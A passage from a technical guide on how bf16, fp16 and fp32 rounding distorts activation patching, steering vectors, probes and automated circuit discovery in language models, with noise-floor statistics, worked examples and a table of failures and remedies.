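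A noise estimate has its own error. Fu and colleagues note that with N runs, the standard error of a standard deviation σ is about σ/√(2(N − 1)), which is 10% of σ for 50 runs and 50% for three. Patching experiments usually have many prompts, so it takes less compute to run each prompt at two batch sizes and pool the differences. If the errors at the two sizes are independent, the standard deviation of the differences is √2 times that of a single measurement, so differences with a standard deviation of 0.113 logits correspond to a noise of 0.08 logits.

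These measurements should use the prompt lengths and batch sizes of the actual experiment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which trained models to be less sensitive to rounding, found that some tensor shapes are batch-invariant by accident. A researcher who tests only 512-token prompts can therefore measure zero noise and miss substantial noise at other lengths.

*Factorized Context Attention* is one of the few papers to publish a noise floor and use it. It reports a median change of 0.25 in the answer scores and a 90th percentile of 0.63. Changing the batch size altered five or six of 225 answers, depending on how they were read out, and some of these changes offset each other. The paper therefore does not interpret accuracy differences of up to three questions.

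### Rerunning in fp32

Changing the batch size doesn't reveal errors that all bf16 runs share. If bf16 rounds a large coordinate of the residual stream upwards at every batch size, the measured effect may be wrong by the same amount in every run. Comparing the bf16 runs with an fp32 run will reveal this error.

A few dozen prompts, including some with large, small and apparently zero effects, are often enough to compare a bf16 run with an fp32 run. If the model's developers published its weights in bf16, converting them to fp32 is exact and only the arithmetic changes. GPT-2's published weights are in fp32, so loading them in bf16 also rounds the weights, and the two runs use slightly different models.

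### What Khatri measured

The most detailed measurements of rounding noise inside language models are in Khatri's preprint of September 2026. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film reviews, text messages and trivia questions at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, fp16 and bf16, with every prompt padded to 128 tokens. Khatri saved the residual stream after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth, for the last prompt token and for the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The results leave out Gemma in fp16 because its activations overflowed.

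The main measure is the relative distance between the activation vectors a and b from two runs:

relative distance = ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖

At the last prompt token, the medians were:

| Change between the runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000048 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | – |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
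| fp32 to bf16, same batch size | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.0044 |

Changing the batch size moves bf16 activations by around 1%. This is about eight times the fp16 figure, as expected, because bf16 has three fewer fraction bits (2³ = 8). In both formats, a typical coordinate moved by two to four representable steps.

In fp32, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were bitwise identical across batch sizes. Gemma's were not, but they differed by less than one part in a million. Khatri ran Llama and Qwen in fp32 on an A100 and Gemma on a smaller L4, so either the model or the GPU could explain the difference. The 16-bit runs of Llama and Qwen used the L4, so the change of GPU also affects their values in the last row of the table, and only the Gemma column isolates the effect of the number format.

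For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the whole calculation from fp32 to bf16. If their errors were independent, two bf16 runs would be √2, or 1.41, times as far from each other as each is from the fp32 result. The measured ratio is 4.9/4.4 = 1.11, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that bf16 runs share a sizeable part of their error, and that detecting this shared part requires a rerun in fp32.

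Khatri also tested whether larger batches push the activations steadily in one direction. If they did, the distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. In all 224 comparisons in the 16-bit formats, the three distances were about equal, as if each batch size introduced a new random error. The median growth in noise was only 1% per layer, and the deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third. So rounding differences spread through the vector in the early layers but don't then grow exponentially.

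To test whether the noise matters, Khatri trained 768 probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activations, such as whether a message is spam. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one numerical format at batch size 4, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of classifications changed. Under fp32, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 classifications, including those at generated tokens.

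The generated tokens were less stable. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and the 20th token differed in 25% of runs. The corresponding figures for fp16 were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in fp32 no token changed. At the 20th token, probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged, but in only 0.15% of cases where they matched. Most of the changed verdicts therefore came from differences in the text, not directly from rounding in the activations.

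At the 20th token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but average accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Changes on individual prompts can also cancel out in an average patching effect, which is a reason to report the spread across prompts as well.

Khatri tested probes, not interventions, and the results don't apply to patching. Numerical noise rarely changes a probe's classification because most activations are far from the decision boundary, but any change in an activation, however small, changes a logit difference.

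The activation distances are more useful, but converting them into an effect on the logits requires assumptions. Take a steering vector whose length is 1% of the residual stream's, about the size of the bf16 noise in Llama. If the noise were spread evenly over the model's 4,096 coordinates, its component along any fixed direction would be about 1/64 of its length, so the steering vector would be about 64 times larger than the noise along the steering direction. But the noise tended to be larger in the directions in which the activations vary most, and these are likely to matter for the output. The study also covers only one software setup, batches of up to 16, and no mixture-of-experts models. A researcher therefore still has to measure the noise floor in logits on the patched runs.

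### A decision rule for paired effects

A patching effect is a paired measurement, because the patched and corrupted runs use the same prompt. For prompt i:

d_i = patched LD_i − corrupted LD_i

Over n prompts, let d̄ be the mean of these differences and s their standard deviation. The standard error of the mean is s/√n.

Suppose the rounding noise in each d_i has a standard deviation of 0.08 logits and the true effect is 0.05 logits on every prompt, which is 0.7% of the John and Mary scale. On a single prompt the effect is smaller than the noise, so a reading of 0.05 is weak evidence of an effect. Over 100 prompts the standard error is 0.08/√100 = 0.008, so the effect is about six standard errors from zero. Eleven prompts would be enough to put it two standard errors from zero.

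Real effects also vary from prompt to prompt. If this variation had a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, s would be √(0.08² + 0.2²) = 0.215, and with 100 prompts the effect would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero. Rounding would account for 14% of the variance, so removing it completely would help much less than adding more prompts.

A researcher who has chosen one component in advance can accept an effect as real if it meets four conditions:

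1. The null intervention gives exactly zero.
2. The mean effect is at least two standard errors from zero.
3. The mean difference between the effects at two batch sizes is within two of its own standard errors of zero.
4. The effect on the fp32 subset has the same sign and a similar size.

The researcher can't calculate s from a single prompt, so the second condition has to use the noise floor from the batch comparison instead. An effect that fails this condition may still exist. If the mean is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.008, the data are consistent with effects from about −0.006 to 0.026, and the researcher can report that range.

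The calculation for 100 prompts assumes that the rounding errors are independent and average zero. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared single and batched matrix products and found errors that were "far from i.i.d.", that is, far from independent draws from one distribution. The study concerns individual matrix products, so it doesn't establish how strongly the errors in patching effects are correlated across prompts. But even a weak correlation has a large influence. If every pair of prompts has errors with correlation ρ, the standard error becomes

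σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With σ = 0.08, n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.026 instead of 0.008, and the effect of 0.05 falls from six standard errors to 1.9. This correlation is plausible if all the prompts use the same template, because the large coordinates and the kernels are much the same. The usual formula s/√n doesn't detect it, because an error common to all prompts doesn't add to the spread between them. Varying the templates and batch shapes reduces the correlation. Running one prompt 100 times in the same batch doesn't help, because it gives the same number every time.

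More prompts don't remove an average error either. If rounding adds 0.02 logits on average, the measured effect converges on 0.07 instead of the true 0.05. Khatri found no drift between batch sizes, which is reassuring, but all bf16 runs could still share an average error, so the fourth condition is needed.

### Ranking many components

A threshold of two standard errors is too low when a researcher tests every component and picks out the largest effects. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Suppose none of them has any effect and the readings are independent, normally distributed noise. Each reading has about a 1 in 1,450 chance of exceeding 3.2 standard deviations, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 1,024 does. The largest reading is therefore typically about 3.2 standard deviations, or about 3.4 if large negative readings count too.

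On a single prompt with a noise of 0.08, the largest chance reading is 0.26 logits, five times the true effect in the example above. About 270 of the 1,024 heads would read more than 0.05 by chance, so a head with a true effect of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from them. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the largest chance reading to about 0.026, and the real head would stand out.

A cut-off of two standard errors would select about 47 of the 1,024 heads by chance. Keeping the probability of any false selection below 5% requires a cut-off of about 4.1 standard errors, which raises the number of prompts needed for an effect of 0.05 from 11 to 43. The heads at the top of a ranking also tend to have readings above their true effects, because errors that raise a head's reading also raise its rank. Measuring these heads again on new prompts corrects this.

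The ranking of heads is less certain than whether each head's effect differs from zero. With a standard error of 0.008 for each head, the difference between two heads has a standard error of 0.011, so heads whose effects are less than about 0.023 apart can easily swap ranks. An error in the corrupted run shifts the readings of all heads by the same amount, so it does not affect their order. But it can make every head appear to have a small effect, so this baseline needs to be measured as carefully as the patched runs.

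Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect, averaged over 500 prompts, is two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. This standard deviation measures the spread between heads, including their real effects, not the rounding noise. Even if all the readings were noise, the rule would select about six or seven of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The readings evidently weren't all noise on the John and Mary task, because all the heads they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already found. On a task without a known circuit, researchers would have to compare the effects with the noise floor to check this.

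### Thresholds in automated circuit discovery

Automated circuit discovery applies patching to every connection between components. The best-known method is ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It treats the model as a graph with these connections as edges. For each edge in turn, it replaces the activation passed along the edge and measures how much the output's divergence from the full model's output increases, usually using KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. Later measurements depend on earlier removals, so if rounding changes one decision, it can change later ones too.

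Researchers generally choose τ to get a circuit of convenient size and accuracy. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses 0.03 in all its experiments, for visualisation and comparability. (It states that a lower threshold gives a sparser circuit, but under ACDC's rule a lower threshold keeps more edges.) *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs ACDC on 256 examples at many thresholds and filters the results by circuit size, KL divergence and accuracy, then a person selects one threshold per model. Neither paper includes the noise floor in its criteria.

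A KL threshold is hard to compare with noise in logits because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. If two tokens share nearly all the probability, and their logit difference changes by δ, then

KL ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × δ²

At p = 0.5, a KL threshold of 0.03 corresponds to a change of about 0.49 logits. Noise of 0.08 logits alone gives a KL divergence of only 0.0008 on average, well below the threshold. But an edge already close to the threshold is more sensitive to noise. If noise turns a change of 0.49 logits into 0.41 or 0.57, the KL divergence becomes 0.021 or 0.041, which could change the decision about that edge on a single prompt.

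The square also means that positive and negative errors both increase the KL divergence, so they don't cancel when a researcher averages over prompts. An edge with no effect therefore has a positive expected score, and the rule for logit differences applies only after the researcher subtracts this background.

In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the background noise in each format by comparing two ways of running the same model, one that processed the whole text at once and one that reused stored keys and values. The KL divergence between the two was 0.0011 in bf16, 0.000018 in fp16 and about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ in fp32. The bf16 figure is 61 times the fp16 figure, close to the 64 expected from squaring Khatri's factor of eight. A threshold of 0.03 is well above all three values, but a threshold of 0.001 would be at the noise floor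 in bf16 if the two outputs came from different kernels.

The same study found a separate problem in the KL calculation itself. PyTorch's formula adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when two distributions are almost the same, and their rounding errors can exceed the true result. Yang and colleagues scored edges with an existing circuit-discovery library and compared each score with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, or more than 10% off:

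| Task and model | Wrong in fp32 | Wrong in fp16 | True top 1,000 edges found in fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary task, GPT-2 small | 19% | 81% | 96% |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | 46% | 7% | 70% |
| Python documentation, 4-layer model | 2% | 54% | 96% |
| John and Mary task, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 81% | 38% |

In fp32, the library's default, the errors were in scores below about 10⁻⁶, so they matter only for very low thresholds. The top 1,000 edges were all correct. In fp16, the errors also affected the ranking of the most important edges, especially in GPT-2 medium. A formula that starts from the differences between logits and adds only non-negative terms removed nearly all the errors in both formats. The formula can't remove rounding noise that is already in the logits, and the 64-bit comparison doesn't measure that noise because it used the same logits.

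Formats with even fewer bits can make ACDC fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, found that ACDC recovered the known circuit on the John and Mary task much less accurately when they rounded all of GPT-2's weights and activations to 8 bits. They give the format's smallest step as 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, and argue that ACDC's thresholds are likely to be smaller. The comparison is only approximate, since the format can represent numbers down to 2⁻⁹ and some published thresholds, such as 0.03, are larger than 0.016. They restored most of the accuracy by keeping the attention head under test in fp32 and the other heads in 8 bits.

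The most direct check of a threshold is to run circuit discovery twice with different batch sizes and compare the circuits. Edges that appear in only one circuit are too close to the threshold to classify. If there are many such edges, the researcher can raise the threshold, use more prompts or move to fp32.

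## When rounding removes or distorts a small intervention

In bf16, rounding can erase a small intervention when it is added to the residual stream, or erase its effect when the logits are written out. This can happen even if every run uses the same kernels and batch size.

### Adding a small number to a large one

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 20 and a steering vector adds 0.05 to it. The next bf16 number is 20.125, and 0.05 is less than half that spacing (0.0625), so the sum rounds back to 20 and the coordinate doesn't change. If the vector adds 0.07 instead, the sum rounds up to 20.125, and the coordinate moves by almost twice the intended amount.

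The steps of a bf16 addition, which Qiu and Yao list, show where the small number goes. The hardware shifts the digits of the smaller number to the right until both numbers have the same exponent. It then adds them and rounds the result to seven fraction bits. With the exponent of 20, the three numbers in binary are:

20 = 1.0100000 × 2^4

0.05 = 0.0000000011001… × 2^4

0.07 = 0.0000000100011… × 2^4

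Only seven binary digits fit after the point. When the numbers are aligned for addition, the first nonzero digit of 0.05 is in the ninth place. That makes 0.05 less than half a unit in the seventh place, so the sum rounds down. The first nonzero digit of 0.07 is in the eighth place and more nonzero digits follow it, so 0.07 is more than half a unit and the sum rounds up.

In bf16, a change smaller than half the spacing between adjacent values is rounded away. For coordinates between 2^e and 2^(e+1), half the spacing is 2^(e−8), which is 1/256 of the coordinate at the lower end of the range and 1/512 at the upper end. A change smaller than 1/512 of a coordinate therefore always vanishes. Between 1/512 and 1/256, it either vanishes or becomes a full step, depending on the coordinate's value. Above 1/256, the coordinate always moves, though often by the wrong amount. The corresponding limits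 are 1/4,096 and 1/2,048 in fp16, and about 1/34 million and 1/17 million in fp32.

### Why more prompts don't help

Unlike many rounding errors, this one doesn't cancel over a large number of prompts. Every value in a bf16 residual stream is already a bf16 number, so it lies in the middle of the range of numbers that round to it. Adding 0.05 to 20, 20.125 or any other bf16 number between 16 and 32 gives a sum that rounds back to the original number, so the change is zero on every prompt with such values.

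If the values were spread evenly between the bf16 numbers, adding 0.05 would push 40% of them past a midpoint (0.05/0.125 = 0.4). Each of these would gain 0.125, so the average gain would be the correct 0.05.

Computing the sum in fp32 and converting it back to bf16 doesn't help either, because the conversion rounds 20.05 to 20 again. The later layers have to receive the fp32 value itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a transformer that keeps the whole residual stream in fp32 and converts each component's output to fp32 before adding it.

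*Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) tested the same kind of loss outside steering, in hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a running state, updates it at every token and writes it back to memory, so rounding can erase a small update to a large stored value. Weng and colleagues stored this state in bf16 instead of fp32, left the rest of each model unchanged, and tested six models on 590 competition mathematics problems. Five of the six produced longer answers. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 85.6% to 70.8%, and the bf16 run hit the length limit on every problem behind that drop.

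They then kept the bf16 format but switched to stochastic rounding, which chooses between the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It would turn 20.05 into 20.125 40% of the time and into 20 otherwise, so the average stays at 20.05. This removed the extra length in four of the five affected models and raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B to 87.6%. The spacing between bf16 values was the same in both experiments, so most of the damage came from rounding errors that repeatedly went in the same direction.

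The experiment is good evidence that absorbed updates can change a model's behaviour. It doesn't show how much absorption weakens a steering vector, because a recurrent state is rounded thousands of times in succession and its errors accumulate from token to token. A steering vector added at one layer is rounded this way only once at each token position.

### The effect on a whole steering vector

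A steering vector changes thousands of coordinates at once, and bf16 rounds each one separately. The outcome depends mainly on the vector's length relative to the residual stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), a study of steering in several model families, sets the strength in these terms:

h′ = h + c × ‖h‖ × d

where d is the steering direction with length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the residual stream vector, and c is the strength. With c = 0.01, the added vector is 1% as long as the residual stream.

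The next table shows what bf16 would do to such a vector. The values come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that the coordinates of h and d are independent and normally distributed, and that h is already in bf16.

| Strength c | Coordinates that don't change | Movement along d, as a share of the intended amount | Cosine between actual and intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
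| 1% | 17% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.3% | 48% | 93% | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 51% | 0.63 |

At a strength of 1%, rounding leaves a sixth of the coordinates unchanged, but others overshoot and compensate, so the overall change is close to the intended vector. At 0.1%, too few coordinates overshoot to compensate. Only half of the intended movement remains, and the actual change points about 50 degrees away from the steering direction.

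To check whether rounding has removed or distorted the intervention in a real model, a researcher can save the residual stream before and after the addition, subtract the first from the second in fp32, and compare the result with the intended vector. This needs no extra forward pass.

Rounding can preserve a vector in an early layer but remove part of the same vector in a late one, because the residual stream grows. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length increased by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, a vector with a strength of 0.43% at the start of that range would have a strength of 0.1% at the end. But *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the length varied little within a layer in seven models, so a few prompts are enough to estimate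 c for a layer. The first token of a prompt needs a separate measurement because the residual stream there often contains a few extremely large values.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named these values and loosely defined a massive activation as one whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper found at most four among roughly 40,000 activations. The largest in Mixtral-8x7B was 7,000, compared with a median of about 0.3.

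For a coordinate near 7,000, the bf16 spacing is 32, so rounding removes any change smaller than 16. For a coordinate near 0.3, a change of 0.001 is large enough to survive rounding.

In more recent measurements, the size of massive activations varies a lot between models. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, the largest activation was 34,656 times the median in Qwen3-8B but only 171 times in OLMo-2. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found values of about 400 in Llama-3.2-1B. They fed it random five-token sequences, and in their example only the first token had massive activations.

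*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (attention or MLP components) add them, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them. They occur almost exclusively at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. The bf16 threshold of 1/512 to 1/256 lies inside that range, so bf16 probably discards some of the model's own additions to those coordinates too.

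Rounding at a massive activation can change both the length and direction of a steering vector. Suppose a vector adds 0.9 to the massive coordinate of Llama-3.2-1B and 0.02 to each of the other 2,047. The small entries have a combined length of 0.02 × √2,047 = 0.905, so the massive coordinate contributes about half of the squared length. At the first token, that coordinate is about 400 and representable values are 2 apart, so rounding removes the 0.9 but preserves most of the rest. The actual change is then about 71% as long as intended and points about 45 degrees away from the intended direction. At the other tokens, rounding leaves the vector nearly unchanged.

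Most vectors have no such large entry, and losing one ordinary coordinate out of 2,048 makes almost no difference. But the usual method of building a steering vector can create a large entry by accident. Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all tokens, and the prompts in one group are 14 tokens long while those in the other are 16. A massive activation of 400 at the first token contributes 400/14 = 28.6 to one average and 400/16 = 25 to the other. The difference of 3.6 becomes an entry in the steering vector, though it reflects only the length of the prompts.

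Leaving the first token and the delimiters out of both the averages and the intervention avoids this, and usually little is lost by not steering them. As Sun and colleagues explain, normalisation divides by a length that the massive coordinates dominate, which shrinks all the others. A small change to an ordinary coordinate of the first token would therefore barely reach the next component even in exact arithmetic. The massive coordinates also distort a steering strength defined by ‖h‖. If the ordinary coordinates are about 0.3, a single value of 400 makes h about 30 times longer at the first token than elsewhere, so the same c adds a vector about 30 times longer there.

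### Patching a whole activation or a single head

Patching the whole residual stream copies the saved bits without any addition, so the patched value is exact if both runs use the same format. Absorption can occur when the researcher patches only one attention head, because the model still has to add the head's output to the residual stream.

Suppose that a coordinate is 20 before the attention component, and the patch raises the component's output there by 0.04. The result depends on the output before the patch:

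| Attention output, corrupted → patched | Exact sum | Sum in bf16 | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.14 | 20.10 → 20.14 | 20.125 → 20.125 | 0 |
| 0.17 → 0.21 | 20.17 → 20.21 | 20.125 → 20.25 | 0.125 |

Unlike a steering vector, the patch changes a number before the computer rounds it to the coarse spacing of the residual stream. If the attention output varies enough from prompt to prompt, the change of 0.04 vanishes in about 68% of cases and becomes 0.125 in the other 32%. A small head effect therefore looks erratic on individual prompts but can still be correct on average over many. However, if a coordinate is so large that the whole attention output is below half the spacing, patching the head doesn't change that coordinate on any prompt.

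When fp32 is not an option, the same arithmetic suggests adding the steering vector to the output of an attention component or MLP, just before the model adds that output to the residual stream. The output is usually much smaller than the residual stream value, so its bf16 spacing is finer. If the output is 0.10, adding 0.05 gives 0.15 almost exactly. Adding the result to a residual stream value of 20 still causes rounding, but the errors now vary between prompts and can average out. This workaround is derived from the arithmetic, and it works only if the component's output varies between prompts by about one bf16 step at the residual stream's magnitude.

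### Rounding at the logits

Rounding the logits can remove an intervention's effect even if the effect persists through every layer. Suppose the true logits are 20.3 for "Mary" and 18.1 for "John", a difference of 2.2. In bf16 they round to 20.25 and 18.125, a difference of 2.125. If a patch raises the true "Mary" logit by 0.01, the logit still rounds to 20.25 and the measured effect is zero. If the patch raises it by 0.02, the logit rounds to 20.375 and the measured effect is 0.125.

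Converting the logits to fp32 before subtracting them doesn't restore anything, because 20.25 is still 20.25 in fp32. The model has to compute the final projection, the matrix multiplication that produces the logits, in fp32 and keep the results in that format. A researcher who needs only one logit difference can also compute it directly:

logit difference = x · (w_Mary − w_John)

Here x is the final normalised residual stream vector, and w_Mary and w_John are the final projection's weights for the two names. Computing this in fp32 takes one vector subtraction and one dot product, and it avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers.

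The rounding error depends on the size of the logits, not on their difference. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the exact probabilities, but it can make the logits so large that bf16 rounds different ones to the same value. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Logits of 1,000 and 1,001 should give the same probabilities, but bf16 rounds both to 1,000, so each probability becomes 50%. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) measured the bf16 error in training runs and found that, relative to the spread of the logits, it grew with the ratio of their mean to that spread. Subtracting the largest logit before the softmax, the usual precaution, can't recover the difference because the logits have already been rounded.

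Pythia-70M, a small language model, is an extreme case. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a median logit of 1,061, while the two highest logits differed by a median of 0.73. The bf16 spacing at that size is 8, so rounding reduces most of these differences to zero. Running the model in bf16 increased its average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) from 4.55 to 6.68 nats. With bf16 weights but fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56. The final projection accounted for 1.7 nats of the 2.1-nat increase, and attention for the other 0.4.

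Rounding can show up as ties between the highest logits. In *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a vision system that chooses where to look, some logits were around 40,000, where adjacent bf16 values are 256 apart. About 10–25% of the system's probability maps had a tied maximum, and computing the logits in fp32 avoided the ties.

Over varied prompts, rounding logits between 16 and 32 acts like random noise, because the exact logits can fall anywhere between two bf16 numbers, which are 0.125 apart in this range. Each logit's error has a standard deviation of 0.125/√12 = 0.036. A patching effect uses four logits, two from each run, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.072 if the four errors are independent. This error, from the last rounding alone, is 1% of the 7.1-logit scale of the John and Mary task.

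An fp32 projection removes only that last rounding, because x already contains errors from earlier layers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two implementations of attention on the same prompts. In fp32, all the logits agreed to within 0.0001. In bf16, the largest logit discrepancy on each prompt averaged 2.08, and the highest-scoring token changed on 8% of prompts. The 2.08 figure reflects the worst case across the whole vocabulary, and the difference between two chosen logits will usually be more stable.

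### Normalised scores with a small gap

The usual patching score divides the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. Rounding affects all three runs, and a small gap magnifies the errors. If each logit difference has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and the gap is G, a component with a true score of zero has an error of about

√2 × σ / G

When two bf16 logits lie between 16 and 32, the rounding error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.051. The normalized patching score subtracts two such differences and divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With a gap of 7.1, the resulting error in the score is 0.01. With a gap of 0.5, it is 0.14, which could be mistaken for the effect of a moderately important component.

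With a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 0.72, but it understates the problem when the gap is this small. The measured gap itself has an error of 0.072, so it is negative on roughly one prompt in twelve, which reverses the sign of the score. It can also round to exactly zero, which makes the score undefined.

One such prompt can spoil an average. Suppose that nine prompts have a gap of 7.1 and a tenth has a gap of 0.1. If the researcher computes a score for each prompt and averages the ten scores, the tenth prompt alone contributes an error of about 0.07. A safer method is to average the effects and the gaps first, and then divide:

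score = mean of (patched LD − corrupted LD) / mean of (clean LD − corrupted LD)

This reduces the error to about 0.004, because the tenth prompt no longer has its own tiny denominator. The two methods measure slightly different quantities, since the second gives more weight to prompts with a large gap. Reporting the effects in logits as well avoids the problem and shows whether a high score comes from a large effect or a small gap.

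A small gap is also a reason to reconsider the prompts. If the model behaves almost the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching has little behaviour to restore.

### The smallest useful steering coefficient

Researchers sometimes want to know how quickly the output starts to change as they begin to steer. This is the slope of the logit difference at α = 0. The simplest estimate uses one small coefficient:

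slope ≈ (LD(α) − LD(0)) / α

In exact arithmetic, a smaller α gives a better estimate, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Below a certain α, rounding reverses this, because the numerator has a rounding error that doesn't shrink in proportion to α, and dividing by α magnifies it.

Suppose that the true logit difference is LD(0) + α + 0.25α², so the correct slope is 1. If the rounding error in the numerator is 0.08 logits, the errors in the slope are:

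| α | Error from curvature (0.25α) | Error from rounding (0.08/α) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The best coefficient is √(0.08/0.25) = 0.57, where the two errors are equal. Even at that coefficient, the estimate from a single prompt is off by up to 28%. Averaging over 100 prompts with independent errors reduces the rounding error to 0.008, which lowers the best coefficient to 0.18 and the total error to 9%.

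Steering in both directions is a cheaper improvement:

slope ≈ (LD(α) − LD(−α)) / 2α

The squared term cancels and the rounding error halves. Only odd terms, such as a cubic, still cause a curvature error. If the curve also has a 0.1α³ term, the total error at α = 0.57 is about 0.10 instead of 0.28 or more.

Lower noise helps with both formulas. If fp16 reduces the noise in the logit difference by a factor of eight, as it did for Khatri's activations, the one-sided formula's best coefficient and error both fall by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With fp32, both could fall by a factor of about 256.

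As α falls, a slope estimated in bf16 tends to be stable at first, then erratic, and finally zero. It becomes exactly zero once every entry of αv is too small to change its coordinate, because the steered and unsteered runs are then identical. A zero slope at the smallest values of α is therefore not evidence that the direction has no effect.

To find the smallest useful coefficient, the researcher can halve α repeatedly and plot the slope each time. Where several successive slopes agree to within the noise, both errors are small, and the smallest α in that range is the limit. If no slopes agree, the researcher needs more prompts or a more precise format.

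Attribution patching uses the gradient, which gives the slope at α = 0 without a small step, but bf16 gradients can also be unreliable. In *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), the bf16 and fp32 gradients in the lowest 12 layers of Gemma-4-12B pointed in largely unrelated directions on text prompts of about 2,260 tokens. The cosine between them ranged from −0.47 to 0.36, with a median of −0.13. The problem was milder on prompts of about 730 tokens, where the median was 0.48.

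Other bf16 gradients are usually accurate. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* computed a quantity from gradients in bf16 and fp32, and the results agreed closely for most texts, but for four texts the bf16 result was between 7.7 and 1,211 times too large. Computing the gradients of the lower half of the network in fp32 removed most of the error. An average over many texts can hide such failures or be badly distorted by one of them, so a few gradients at the layer of interest are worth checking against fp32.

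### Failures, symptoms and remedies

The symptoms and remedies in this table mostly follow from the arithmetic. The papers on logits and gradients tested fp32 as a remedy.

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream absorbs a small steering vector | The effect is exactly zero at low coefficients, then appears abruptly | Keep the residual stream in fp32 from the intervention onwards, or use a larger coefficient |
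| A massive coordinate absorbs its part of the vector | The actual change points away from the steering vector at the first token or at delimiters | Leave these tokens out of the averages and the intervention |
| A patched head's small difference rounds away | The effect is zero on some prompts and too large on others | Average over varied prompts, or keep the residual stream in fp32 |
| bf16 rounds the logits | Logit differences are multiples of a fixed step, and top tokens tie | Compute the final projection or the logit difference in fp32 |
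| The gap between clean and corrupted runs is small | Scores are far outside the range from 0 to 1, or have the wrong sign | Average effects and gaps before dividing, and report effects in logits |
| The coefficient is too small to measure a slope | The slope becomes erratic as the coefficient falls, then drops to zero | Use the range where the slope is stable, and steer in both directions |
| A bf16 gradient is wrong | It disagrees with the fp32 gradient on the same prompt | Compute gradients in fp32, at least in the lower layers |

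## Choosing the number format

For most patching and steering experiments, the safest choice is to use fp32 throughout, if the model fits in GPU memory. Rounding in fp32 rarely matters for effects large enough to report. If the model doesn't fit, a researcher can keep the weights in 16 bits and do the arithmetic in fp32. Running everything in fp16 or bf16 takes less memory and compute but needs more checks.

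| Choice | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | Rounding of activations, compared with bf16 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 throughout | 32 GB | 65,536 times finer | Memory and time |
| bf16 weights, fp32 arithmetic | 16 GB, plus one matrix at a time in fp32 | 65,536 times finer | Time |
| fp16 throughout | 16 GB | 8 times finer | Overflow above 65,504 |
| bf16 throughout | 16 GB | – | Largest rounding errors |

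### The cost of fp32

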